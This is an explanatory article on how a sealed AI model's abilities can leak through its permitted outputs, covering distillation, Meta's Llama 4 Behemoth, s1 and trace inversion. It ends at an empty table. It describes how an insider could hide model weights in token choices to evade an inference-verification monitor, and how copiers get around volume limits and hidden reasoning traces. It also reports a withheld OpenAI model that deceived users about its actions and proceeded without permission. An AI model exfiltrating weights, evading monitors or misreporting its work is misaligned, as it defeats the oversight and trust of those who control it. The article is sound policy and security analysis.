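# Capability leakage from a sealed AI model through its permitted outputs

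## What sealing a model means and how its answers can teach another system

Capability leakage is the transfer of an AI model's abilities to another system, or to people, through the model's output rather than through a copy of the model. A company can keep a model on its own computers, let nobody copy it, and still sell its answers. A customer who collects enough of those answers can train a second model on them, and the second model may be able to do much of what the first one does. So far this has mostly been a commercial worry about one firm copying another's product. It would become a matter of international security if governments agreed to lock away a dangerous model while some people kept using it, because its answers would still get out.

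### Weights, training and queries

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever a user types. The file for a leading model probably takes up several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Anyone who has the weights can run, change and build on the model without the team or the money that went into making it.

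A language model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a passage of text, computes the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a general-purpose model. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out.

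More training usually follows. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a test or a judge scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Both matter for leakage because people can apply them to a model that somebody else built, usually an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

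Inference, which means running a finished model on a query, does not change the model's weights. The program computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models write out their intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. Providers often hide the trace and show a short reasoning summary instead. Inference takes far less hardware than training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few chips is enough to run it afterwards.

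### Why anyone would keep a dangerous model

A training halt is an agreed stop to training above a set limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants such a halt. Leakage matters if the halt begins when some model shows a dangerous capability, because the states then have to decide what to do with a model that already exists.

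Deletion is the obvious answer, but it is hard to prove. Barnett, who also writes from MIRI, points out that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies as it runs. The developer has the best access to these copies and may also want to hide one. A state could therefore delete everything it has and still fail to convince its rivals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The difficulty helps MIRI's case for never training such models, but the argument about copies holds even if one rejects that case.

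A state in this position would lose something useful by deleting the model, while its rival might not. Safety researchers would want to study how the model acquired the dangerous capability and whether earlier tests could have caught it. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help the people who fix them, and a model strong in biology may be useful in medicine. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, accordingly list both weight security and "structured access", meaning controlled access for a limited set of users, among the measures a halt could use.

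A sealed model is a model whose weights stay locked in a verified facility and that people may run only for approved purposes. A permitted output is an answer that the model gives to an approved query and that is allowed to leave the facility.

Barnett has little confidence that states could contain a dangerous model. Somebody may have copied it before monitoring began, and a few chips are enough to run it, so he thinks not training the model at all would be far less costly. His objection concerns stolen weights, but capability leakage can happen even when nobody has stolen them.

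### What a verifier can establish

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifying permitted use comes down to two conditions. The verifier must know of every running copy of the model, and every known copy must run under the agreed oversight. They think the most promising way to know of every copy is to keep the weights in a few monitored places that are secure even against their own operators.

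Even then, the finding that the weights stayed inside is statistical. An insider who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends out. Where two words are almost equally likely, the insider picks one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1, and an accomplice outside decodes the message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the facility log every query, every answer and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. A separate trusted machine then re-runs a secretly chosen sample of the queries with the same seed and compares the results with the logged answers word by word.

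An honest server should reproduce the same tokens, but tiny rounding differences between runs make the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions, and the insider can hide data in the choice of token there. The verifier can limit how much gets through. If the check would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, that position carries at most log₂ *k* hidden bits. That is zero bits when only one token passes, one bit when two pass, and about 16 when any token in the vocabulary would pass. For one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues brought the total below 0.5% of what an unchecked insider could send. They estimate that leaking a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

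A patient insider might accept that. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up weak evidence across many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm under a fixed limit, however long the monitoring lasts. Their guarantee assumes that the rounding noise measured on trusted traffic matches the noise in operation. Rinberg and colleagues make their own assumptions, including an honest checking machine, a log that nobody can alter and no signalling through the timing of replies.

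A verifier can also hope to establish that each logged query was of an approved kind. Measurements of the chips help little with this. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's power draw and data traffic to look very similar whether it is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Somebody has to read the log, or trust a program that sorts queries and answers into permitted and forbidden. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to verify that such a program is running properly when the operator is an adversary. A facility that both sides trust could partly address this by repeating the sorting on a sample.

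Even if the re-run matches every word, so that the answers hold no hidden bits, and every query was approved, a recipient can still train a model on the answers. Distillation uses ordinary text. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that it calls for "an entirely different set of defenses". The check applies only to answers as they leave the facility, so it doesn't limit what recipients do with them later.

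Approving queries one at a time also doesn't limit what many answers can teach together. A hundred thousand worked solutions to chemistry problems are a training set, even if each would pass inspection by itself. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a copier by the total number of calls to the model, the number of distinct prompts, and what the interface permits, such as whether users may write the opening words of the model's reply. A rule about the subject of each query restricts none of these. The verifier could add a limit on totals, and Rinberg and colleagues recommend limits on volume per user. Copiers of commercial services get around such limits by opening many accounts. That would be harder at a facility with a short list of vetted users, though the users could still pool the answers they receive.

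Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states could one day verify that a model's outputs were generated as claimed, but that it would take a separate analysis to determine whether a verified rule achieves its policy aim. A rule on permitted use could be followed exactly while the ability it was meant to contain appeared elsewhere.

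### How ability leaves in an answer

The most direct route is to train another model on the answers. In this process, called distillation, a teacher model produces the answers and a student model learns from them. Developers routinely distill their own models. Toner notes that Google makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Outsiders can do it too. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that copying a language model in this way takes only standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of the teacher's design.

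An outsider has less information to train a student model on. In the classical method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. If asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, and the student learns from both numbers. Users of a commercial service typically see only the words the teacher chose. A visible reasoning trace can make up for some of the loss, because the student can imitate the steps as well as the conclusion.

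*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) concludes that access to a teacher's answers alone is enough to approximate the teacher or partly reconstruct it. It traces this line of work to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues showed that small models could be copied with high fidelity using a moderate number of queries. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but that it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own. These claims are compatible because a small classifier has few parameters to determine, whereas a language model has so many that its answers determine only part of its behaviour, so a student may match the teacher on familiar questions and fail on unfamiliar ones.

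A sealed model can also help train another system without being imitated by it. Training data that a model writes is called synthetic data, and it includes tasks and grades as well as answers and reasoning. For example, a hospital group with permission to use a sealed model for medicine could ask it which of two draft diagnoses is better. Ten thousand of these verdicts could supply the scores for reinforcement learning of the group's own diagnostic model, though every query would be medical and every answer a single word. Such grades are already a normal part of training, and Toner includes machine-made rankings and ratings among the training data of frontier models. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that producing good synthetic data will one day take more computation than the training that uses it. Most of the computation would then go into running a model, which limits on training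 do not cover.

In the remaining route, people ask the sealed model a research question and take away the finding, without training a student. Toner observes that a trade secret in AI design often comes to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that can be very valuable. Limits on the volume of answers would not stop a leak that short. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold. Human researchers invented it, but a sealed model good at AI research could come up with similar ideas, and Barnett worries that such a model could drive rapid progress merely by running.

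### A result and a capability

Releasing a sealed model's findings is different from releasing its ability to make them. If a sealed model proves a theorem and its keepers publish the proof, outsiders gain that theorem, but they get better at proving others only as far as mathematicians learn from reading it, as they do from any good proof. A capability also applies to questions nobody has asked yet, so the way to test whether it has leaked is to give the recipient new problems of the same difficulty, without the sealed model, and see whether the success rate has gone up.

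The distinction between results and capability is unclear in two cases. A large number of results can transfer capability, since a thousand proofs with their steps written out are also a thousand training examples. Some single results also raise capability directly. For example, a cheaper training method makes every later model that uses it stronger for the same money. An agreement that freely released research results because they are only results would release both kinds.

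### The nearest real cases

No state has sealed a model under an international agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the halt they propose does not exist. So evidence about leakage has to come from situations that share only some features of a seal.

A company that withholds a large model and trains smaller ones on its output resembles the sealed case in one respect, since the weights stay inside while part of the capability gets out. But the company owns both teacher and student, so it can use the teacher's full probabilities and as many queries as it can pay for. The case therefore shows what transfers when nobody is trying to prevent it. Controlled experiments can measure the transfer much more exactly, because the experimenter knows every example the student received and can test the student before and after training. However, these experiments are small,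 and their models are mostly less capable than one that would prompt a halt.

No experiment matches the determination of the copiers or the millions of exchanges in the copying campaigns that American developers reported in 2026. However, those campaigns took place on services open to almost any customer, whereas the operators of a sealed facility would know their users by name. Research results from unreleased models look most like permitted outputs, because the model stayed closed and only its answers came out. But the developer chose the questions and what to publish, and no outside verifier reviewed the log, so these cases are better evidence of what can leave than of whether a check would have detected it.

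Work on defences also comes from the commercial setting, where a provider tries to make its answers less useful to copiers without annoying customers. There would be less room to alter a sealed model's answers, because its users would be doctors or engineers who need correct ones. The rules of a halt exist only as drafts. Readers can check the wording for gaps but can only guess how states would apply the rules.

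## An unreleased model as teacher: Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. It also described Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of the family, which it had used as a teacher for the released models but kept on its own computers. Almost everything public about Behemoth's role as teacher comes from Meta's release announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later technical paper with nearly the same title, relies on that announcement for its account of the distillation.

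All three are mixture-of-experts models, so they use only some of their weights for each token. In Maverick, for example, a token passes through a shared block of weights and one of 128 specialised blocks, called experts. The total number of weights determines the file size, while the number active per token largely determines how much computation it takes to train and run the model.

| Model | Total weights | Weights active per token | Experts | Weights released |
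|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | no |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | yes |
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | yes |

### Training the student alongside the teacher

Developers usually finish training the teacher, then run it over the student's training text to compute the probability it gives to each possible next token. With a teacher of Behemoth's size, this would take a great deal of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active weight per token: two for the forward pass, which computes the probabilities, and four for working out how to change the weights. If Meta trained Behemoth once on all of the 30 trillion or so tokens in its data mixture, the rule gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, a forum post about the release. Training Maverick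 on the same text would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Just running the finished Behemoth over that text would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times as much as training Maverick.

Meta avoided most of this computation through what it called codistillation. It computed the probabilities during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, so it seems to have reused the forward passes from Behemoth's own training to train Maverick. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for data that it had added for Maverick. If Meta did reuse those passes, Maverick learned partly from a Behemoth that was still being trained.

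Meta credited codistillation with "substantial quality improvements across end task evaluation metrics". Its announcement doesn't quantify these improvements or compare Maverick with a version trained without Behemoth. It is also unclear whether Scout was trained the same way, because Meta credited distillation for the quality of both released models but named only Maverick in the technical passage. Meta said that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, but that comparison doesn't isolate Behemoth's contribution from everything else Meta did. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one of the headline results, Maverick's high place on a public leaderboard, belonged to a variant tuned for conversation rather than the model people could download, and that researchers accused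 Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking.

Meta said in April 2025 that it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was "still training". It claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. DeepLearning.AI reported that an early version trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta never released the model. According to *llama 4*, a page on the technologist Glenn Lockwood's personal site, Meta aborted it because it performed poorly. The page is one person's notes, and Meta's own claims were more favorable, so this reason is less certain than the fact that Behemoth was never released.

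Maverick still remained available. If a seal had required only that Behemoth's weights stay inside the facility, Meta could have complied and still published a student model that had learned from Behemoth. A verifier reading Behemoth's outgoing answers would also have found nothing, because the transfer took place inside the facility during training, and the capability left in the weights of another model. A seal would therefore have to cover the weights of every model that the operators train with access to the sealed one.

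### Soft targets and hard targets

Meta's students learned from two kinds of target, which Meta combined in a single loss, the number that training tries to make small. Write *z*(*w*) for the score that the teacher gives to token *w*. The formula that turns these scores into probabilities is

*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The number *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher *T* flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The student computes its own probabilities *q*(*w*) in the same way from its own scores.

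The teacher's probabilities are the soft targets. The usual measure of how far the student is from them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) ln(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)).

It is zero when the two distributions give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Because the teacher's probability multiplies each term, the penalty is largest when the student assigns too little probability to tokens that the teacher makes likely.

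A hard target is a single token *y*, with no information about the alternatives. The loss is −ln *q*(*y*), which is small if the student gave that token a high probability. In ordinary pre-training, *y* is the next token in the text. Meta presumably used the term in this sense, although the announcement does not define it. For an outsider copying a model through its answers, *y* is the token that the teacher wrote.

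The classical method of 2015 adds the two losses together with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

*L* = λ *T*² KL(*p*‖*q*) + (1 − λ)(−ln *q*(*y*)).

A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments that the soft targets produce, and the factor *T*² keeps them from becoming too small relative to those from the hard targets. Meta said that its loss function "dynamically weights" soft and hard targets during training, so λ changes over time. It has not published the schedule or the temperature, if it used one.

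### What one sampled word leaves out

Suppose a medical text reads "Fever, headache and a stiff neck suggest", and only "meningitis", "influenza" or "migraine" can follow. The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The student, which has learned less medicine, gives them 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. At *T* = 1, training moves the student's score for each word in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. A soft target is the teacher's probability for that word. A hard target is one for the sampled word and zero for the others.

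| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the full distribution | Push from the single word "meningitis" | Push from the single word "influenza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| influenza | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| migraine | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The full distribution gives the student a correction of the right size for each word at once. The student's estimate for influenza is nearly right and hardly moves, while its estimate for migraine is eight times too high and drops sharply. A higher temperature would make the order of the less likely words clearer. At *T* = 2 the teacher's probabilities become about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

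If the student is trained only on the word "meningitis", its probability for influenza falls, even though it was already slightly too low. The word would have the same effect if it came from a teacher that gave meningitis a 99% probability. A quarter of the time, the teacher's sampled word will be "influenza", which moves the student away from the most likely diagnosis.

These errors cancel over many samples. If the teacher answers many times, 70% of the samples will be "meningitis", 25% "influenza" and 5% "migraine", and the pushes will average +0.30, +0.05 and −0.35, the same as from the full distribution. The average hard loss in this example is 1.09, made up of 0.34 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 0.75 for the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so it can reduce the average hard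 loss only by reducing the divergence. A student that trains on enough sampled text therefore learns toward the same distribution as one that sees every probability.

It needs far more examples, though. To estimate the 25% for influenza with a standard error of five percentage points, a copier would have to ask the question about 75 times. A word with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about one in a thousand answers, whereas a soft target gives its probability every time.

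In practice a copier would usually ask many related questions, rather than repeat one, and let the errors average out across them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* gives a bound for a copier that controls *K* accounts, each sending *T* queries (here *T* is a count, not a temperature). If the answers are independent, the gap between the student's loss on the collected answers and its expected loss on the teacher's answers in general shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*), so four times as many answers halve the gap. The bound covers only the kind of question the student was trained on, and it does not guarantee that the student is large enough to learn everything the teacher can do.

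### Which parts of Meta's method survive a seal

If only text leaves the facility, the recipient has no *p*(*w*) to put into the Kullback-Leibler formula. It therefore has no soft targets, and it can't apply temperature because it has no teacher's scores to divide. The facility would have to make sure that no probabilities leave with the text. Some commercial services have offered the probabilities of the few most likely tokens alongside an answer, and a copier could use these as partial soft targets. A doctor who wants a diagnosis can usually do without them. The operators would also want to leave them out for security, since an insider could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of the numbers.

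Codistillation from a sealed model is also impossible. It took Meta little extra compute because Behemoth was already in training, whereas a sealed model has finished training and every answer requires a fresh run. Meta could also use Behemoth to compute probabilities for trillions of tokens of existing text. An outside user can only ask a sealed model to write something new or comment on a text.

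A sealed model's output would also be too small to pre-train a student at Meta's scale. A facility that released a billion tokens a day would need about 82 years to release 30 trillion, the size of Meta's data mixture. But at the same rate, a hundred thousand worked answers of a thousand tokens each would take less than two and a half hours, and that is plenty for fine-tuning. A copier would therefore start with an open-weight model, which already has general knowledge and fluent language, and use the sealed model's answers only to teach it the missing skill. Anyone designing a limit on volume would have to base it on what fine-tuning needs, which is far less than pre-training needs.

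A copier can still use the loss on hard targets when the teacher is sealed, because it requires only text. Using text also avoids a constraint of Meta's approach. Comparing two distributions token by token requires the student and teacher to share a vocabulary, which is easy to arrange when one company designs both. Written answers work with any student, because the student's own tokenizer can process them. If the answers include reasoning traces, a copier may not need many of them. The s1 experiment, discussed next, used only a thousand examples.

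A model can also help train another by grading training examples. Before fine-tuning Maverick, Meta had Llama models pick out the easy examples, which made up more than half the data, and trained on the rest. It found that choosing hard examples also helped in the reinforcement learning that followed. Meta did not say whether Behemoth was one of the judges. An outside developer could have a sealed model sort training examples in the same way, with one-word answers like the hospital group's verdicts on draft diagnoses.

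### Training a withheld model further

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason closer to the one that would set off a training halt. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it followed human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission.

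According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, OpenAI hopes to reuse the cancelled model's base model, the general-purpose model underneath the finished product, to build future GPT-6 models. A developer that trains a base model further starts with everything the model can already do, and the new training adds to that or alters it. Meta's Maverick, by contrast, started with its own weights and learned what it could from Behemoth's probabilities. Reusing a base model is not capability leakage as defined here, because no ability passes through outputs.

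The two routes would also call for different checks under a seal. Further training changes the weights. If the operators answered logged queries with the altered model, a trusted machine re-running those queries on the original weights would get different outputs, and the verifier would notice. If they trained a copy on chips that answered no logged queries, the re-run would not reveal it. The verifier could catch that only by knowing of every copy, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a separate condition. Distillation from permitted outputs would pass both checks.

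OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether the two share a base model. No evidence has turned up that OpenAI trained a later model on GPT-6.1 Astra's outputs, and none of the three news reports mentions it. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with this release, but those guard against outsiders and don't show whether OpenAI itself trained on the older model's outputs. The first place to check is the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. It would not be surprising if OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra's outputs, since developers routinely distill their own models.

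## Reasoning skill copied from few examples: s1 and trace inversion

How much output a copier needs depends on what it wants to copy and on what its own model can already do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on its answers, and some reported nearly matching it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and concluded that most of ChatGPT's ability had not transferred to the small models.

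### What imitating ChatGPT copied

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights that were fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT on up to 150 million tokens of its conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models scored no higher than before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower, and training them on more conversations didn't help.

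The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original model to 98% for the imitation model. Workers without expertise in the subject could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

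Copying one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on these raised the score of the model with 13 billion weights from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training it on the general conversations instead lowered its score to 15%.

They inferred that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. A larger starting model helped far more than extra imitation data. If so, copiers pose little threat to a developer with a big lead. But the starting models of 2023 were weak, and the imitation data consisted of answers without long reasoning traces. They also note that they used ChatGPT only as a source of text to imitate, and that a copier might get further by using it in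 reinforcement learning.

The Natural Questions result is more relevant to a sealed model. A facility that approves a model for medicine will release answers about medicine, which is the kind of concentrated data that worked.

### A thousand reasoning traces

Less than two years later, a much stronger starting model and visible reasoning traces led to a different result. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training set totaled 4.7 million tokens, and training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The paper gives no price, but renting the chips at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $21.

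The hardest mathematics test in the s1 paper was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The original Qwen model solved 26.7% of its 30 problems, the fine-tuned model, s1-32B, solved 50%, and Gemini, the teacher model, solved 60%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions at doctoral level, Qwen scored 49.0% and s1-32B scored 56.6%.

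Muennighoff and colleagues' headline figure is higher, 56.7% on AIME. They got it by adding the word "Wait" where the model would have ended its reasoning, which often led it to find a mistake. That technique uses nothing from the teacher, so 50% is the better measure of the thousand traces' effect. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50% and the teacher's 60% is three problems.

The choice of the thousand examples mattered a great deal. The researchers began with 59,029 questions and removed those that the original Qwen model or a smaller version of it could already answer. From the rest they drew questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. Training on a thousand questions picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, which differs from the chosen thousand's score by well within the margin of error.

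The researchers had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions before they chose the thousand, which weakens the claim that a thousand answers are enough. But a week after the first release, they replaced Gemini's traces for the same thousand questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and the new version, s1.1, did even better. A copier could similarly use an open model to choose the questions, then send only the chosen thousand to the sealed model.

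### Transfer or latent skill

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it was pre-trained on, and fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Some of their results fit this explanation. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's thousand solutions correct, so the student can't have been learning mainly from right answers. And a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 of R1's examples scored 49.6% on the 2025 AIME, while s1.1, trained on a thousand, scored 50%. If the examples were teaching the student a new ability, 800 times as many should have produced a higher score.

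The comparison between s1 and s1.1 points the other way. Both used the same student model and questions, but s1 learned from Gemini's traces and scored 26.7% on the 2025 AIME, while s1.1 learned from R1's and scored 50%, a difference of seven problems. R1 might have had ability that Gemini lacked, or its way of writing out steps might be easier to learn from. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

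In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced the origin of the skill sentence by sentence. They had three openly available distilled models answer test questions, then computed the probability of each sentence in the answers under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. If a sentence was much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, they attributed it to the teacher. If those two probabilities were roughly equal but the distilled student's was clearly different, usually higher, they counted the sentence as an existing pattern that distillation had strengthened.

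The distilled models produced both of these types, which together averaged more than 70% of the sentences at each point in an answer. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start, where a model analyses the question and plans. In one of the three models, correct answers had more teacher sentences near the start than wrong answers did. In the two smaller models, strengthened patterns were more common in wrong answers, which suggests that distillation can also strengthen unhelpful patterns. The labels are approximate, since a sentence attributed to the teacher may be one the student could have written anyway.

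A small student model can also fail to learn much of a strong teacher's skill. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports training a student with 1.5 billion weights on reasoning from QwQ-32B, which scores about 50% on the 2025 AIME. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score from 0.8% to 7.1%. The paper's own method, which uses the student's probabilities to choose which continuation of the teacher's reasoning to keep, raised it to 10%. Gains were much larger on school-level word problems, where the score rose from 38.7% to 71.1% with ordinary distillation and 81.9% with the paper's method.

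If the skill was mostly latent in the student, sealing the model did not contain it, because anyone with the open-weight student could bring the skill out using another teacher, as s1.1 did with R1. The loss from a leak is then the difference between what the sealed model's answers can teach and what the best open model's answers can teach. If the skill instead transfers from the sealed model, that model's lead is at risk. In both cases the strength of the models outside matters a lot, and a halt on new training would not recall weights that developers had already published. A seal could leak more without any change at the facility if someone released a better open-weight model within the training limit.

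An experiment could separate the two effects by training one copy of a student model on the closed model's output and another on an open model's output, then testing both on new problems. The next two studies include comparisons of this kind and also remove the reasoning traces.

### Rebuilding hidden traces

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding a model's traces from users prevents its reasoning ability from being copied. Their method, trace inversion, uses the visible traces of an open-weight reasoning model to train a separate model that writes a plausible trace when given a question, its answer and a summary. They then gave that model the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and trained students on the traces it wrote. These traces can be useful to a student even if they don't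 resemble GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The helpers were R1 and a far weaker model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The tests were JEEBench, which contains problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

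| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 28.3 | 16.6 | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 27.6 | 6.3 | 68.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 1.6 | 5.5 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| The weak helper's own traces | 19.7 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak helper | 31.6 | 16.8 | 73.2 | 48.3 |
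| R1's own traces | 43.7 | 23.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as helper | 43.7 | 19.9 | 76.0 | 52.4 |

Training on rebuilt traces raised Qwen's score on JEEBench from 28.3% to 31.6%, a gain of 3.3 points, and Llama's score on MATH500 from 42.1% to 52.4%, a gain of 10.3 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasize larger gaps, which come from comparing these students with ones that scored worse after training than before it. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on the weak helper's own traces, and Llama scored 16.4% on MATH500 after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

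Llama did better on both tests when trained on R1's own traces, which anyone can get without using GPT-5.4 mini, than when trained on the rebuilt ones. Qwen did equally well with either set on JEEBench and better with the rebuilt traces on MATH500. The MATH500 result is hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had tuned the model for this test. It scores very well before fine-tuning, and plain fine-tuning tends to lower its score. Neither student improved on a programming test. The paper's text and tables disagree by a point or two in places.

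These results don't show that trace inversion fails, because R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests (87.1% against 85.1% on JEEBench), which left little to gain from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to matter most when the hidden model is well ahead of any model the copier can get openly, as it would be with a sealed model. In their closest test of that situation, they treated R1 as the hidden teacher and used the weak helper. Rebuilt traces then raised Qwen from 28.3% to 36.3% on JEEBench and Llama from 42.1% to 50.2% on MATH500, about half the gain from R1's real traces.

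Hiding the trace thus seems to weaken the transfer without stopping it. Withholding the summary as well weakens it modestly further. With R1 as helper, this lowered Qwen's score on JEEBench from 43.7% to 41.6%. Ten thousand queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. The copier rebuilds the traces on its own computers, out of a verifier's reach.

### Learning long tasks from visible actions

Exam questions have short answers, but the abilities that would prompt a halt may involve longer work. Breaking into a computer network, for example, takes many steps, each depending on the result of the last. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) studied whether a student can learn work of this length from a closed teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which already had reasoning training.

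The researchers tested the students on AppWorld, where a model operates everyday applications for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it repairs faults in real software projects. They recorded the teacher's actions on separate training tasks and trained the students to produce the same actions, leaving the space for a reasoning trace empty. In a variant, they added the short reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies. An extra penalty kept the students close to their original behaviour on unrelated text. At test time the students wrote out their own reasoning as usual. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

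| Student and test | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
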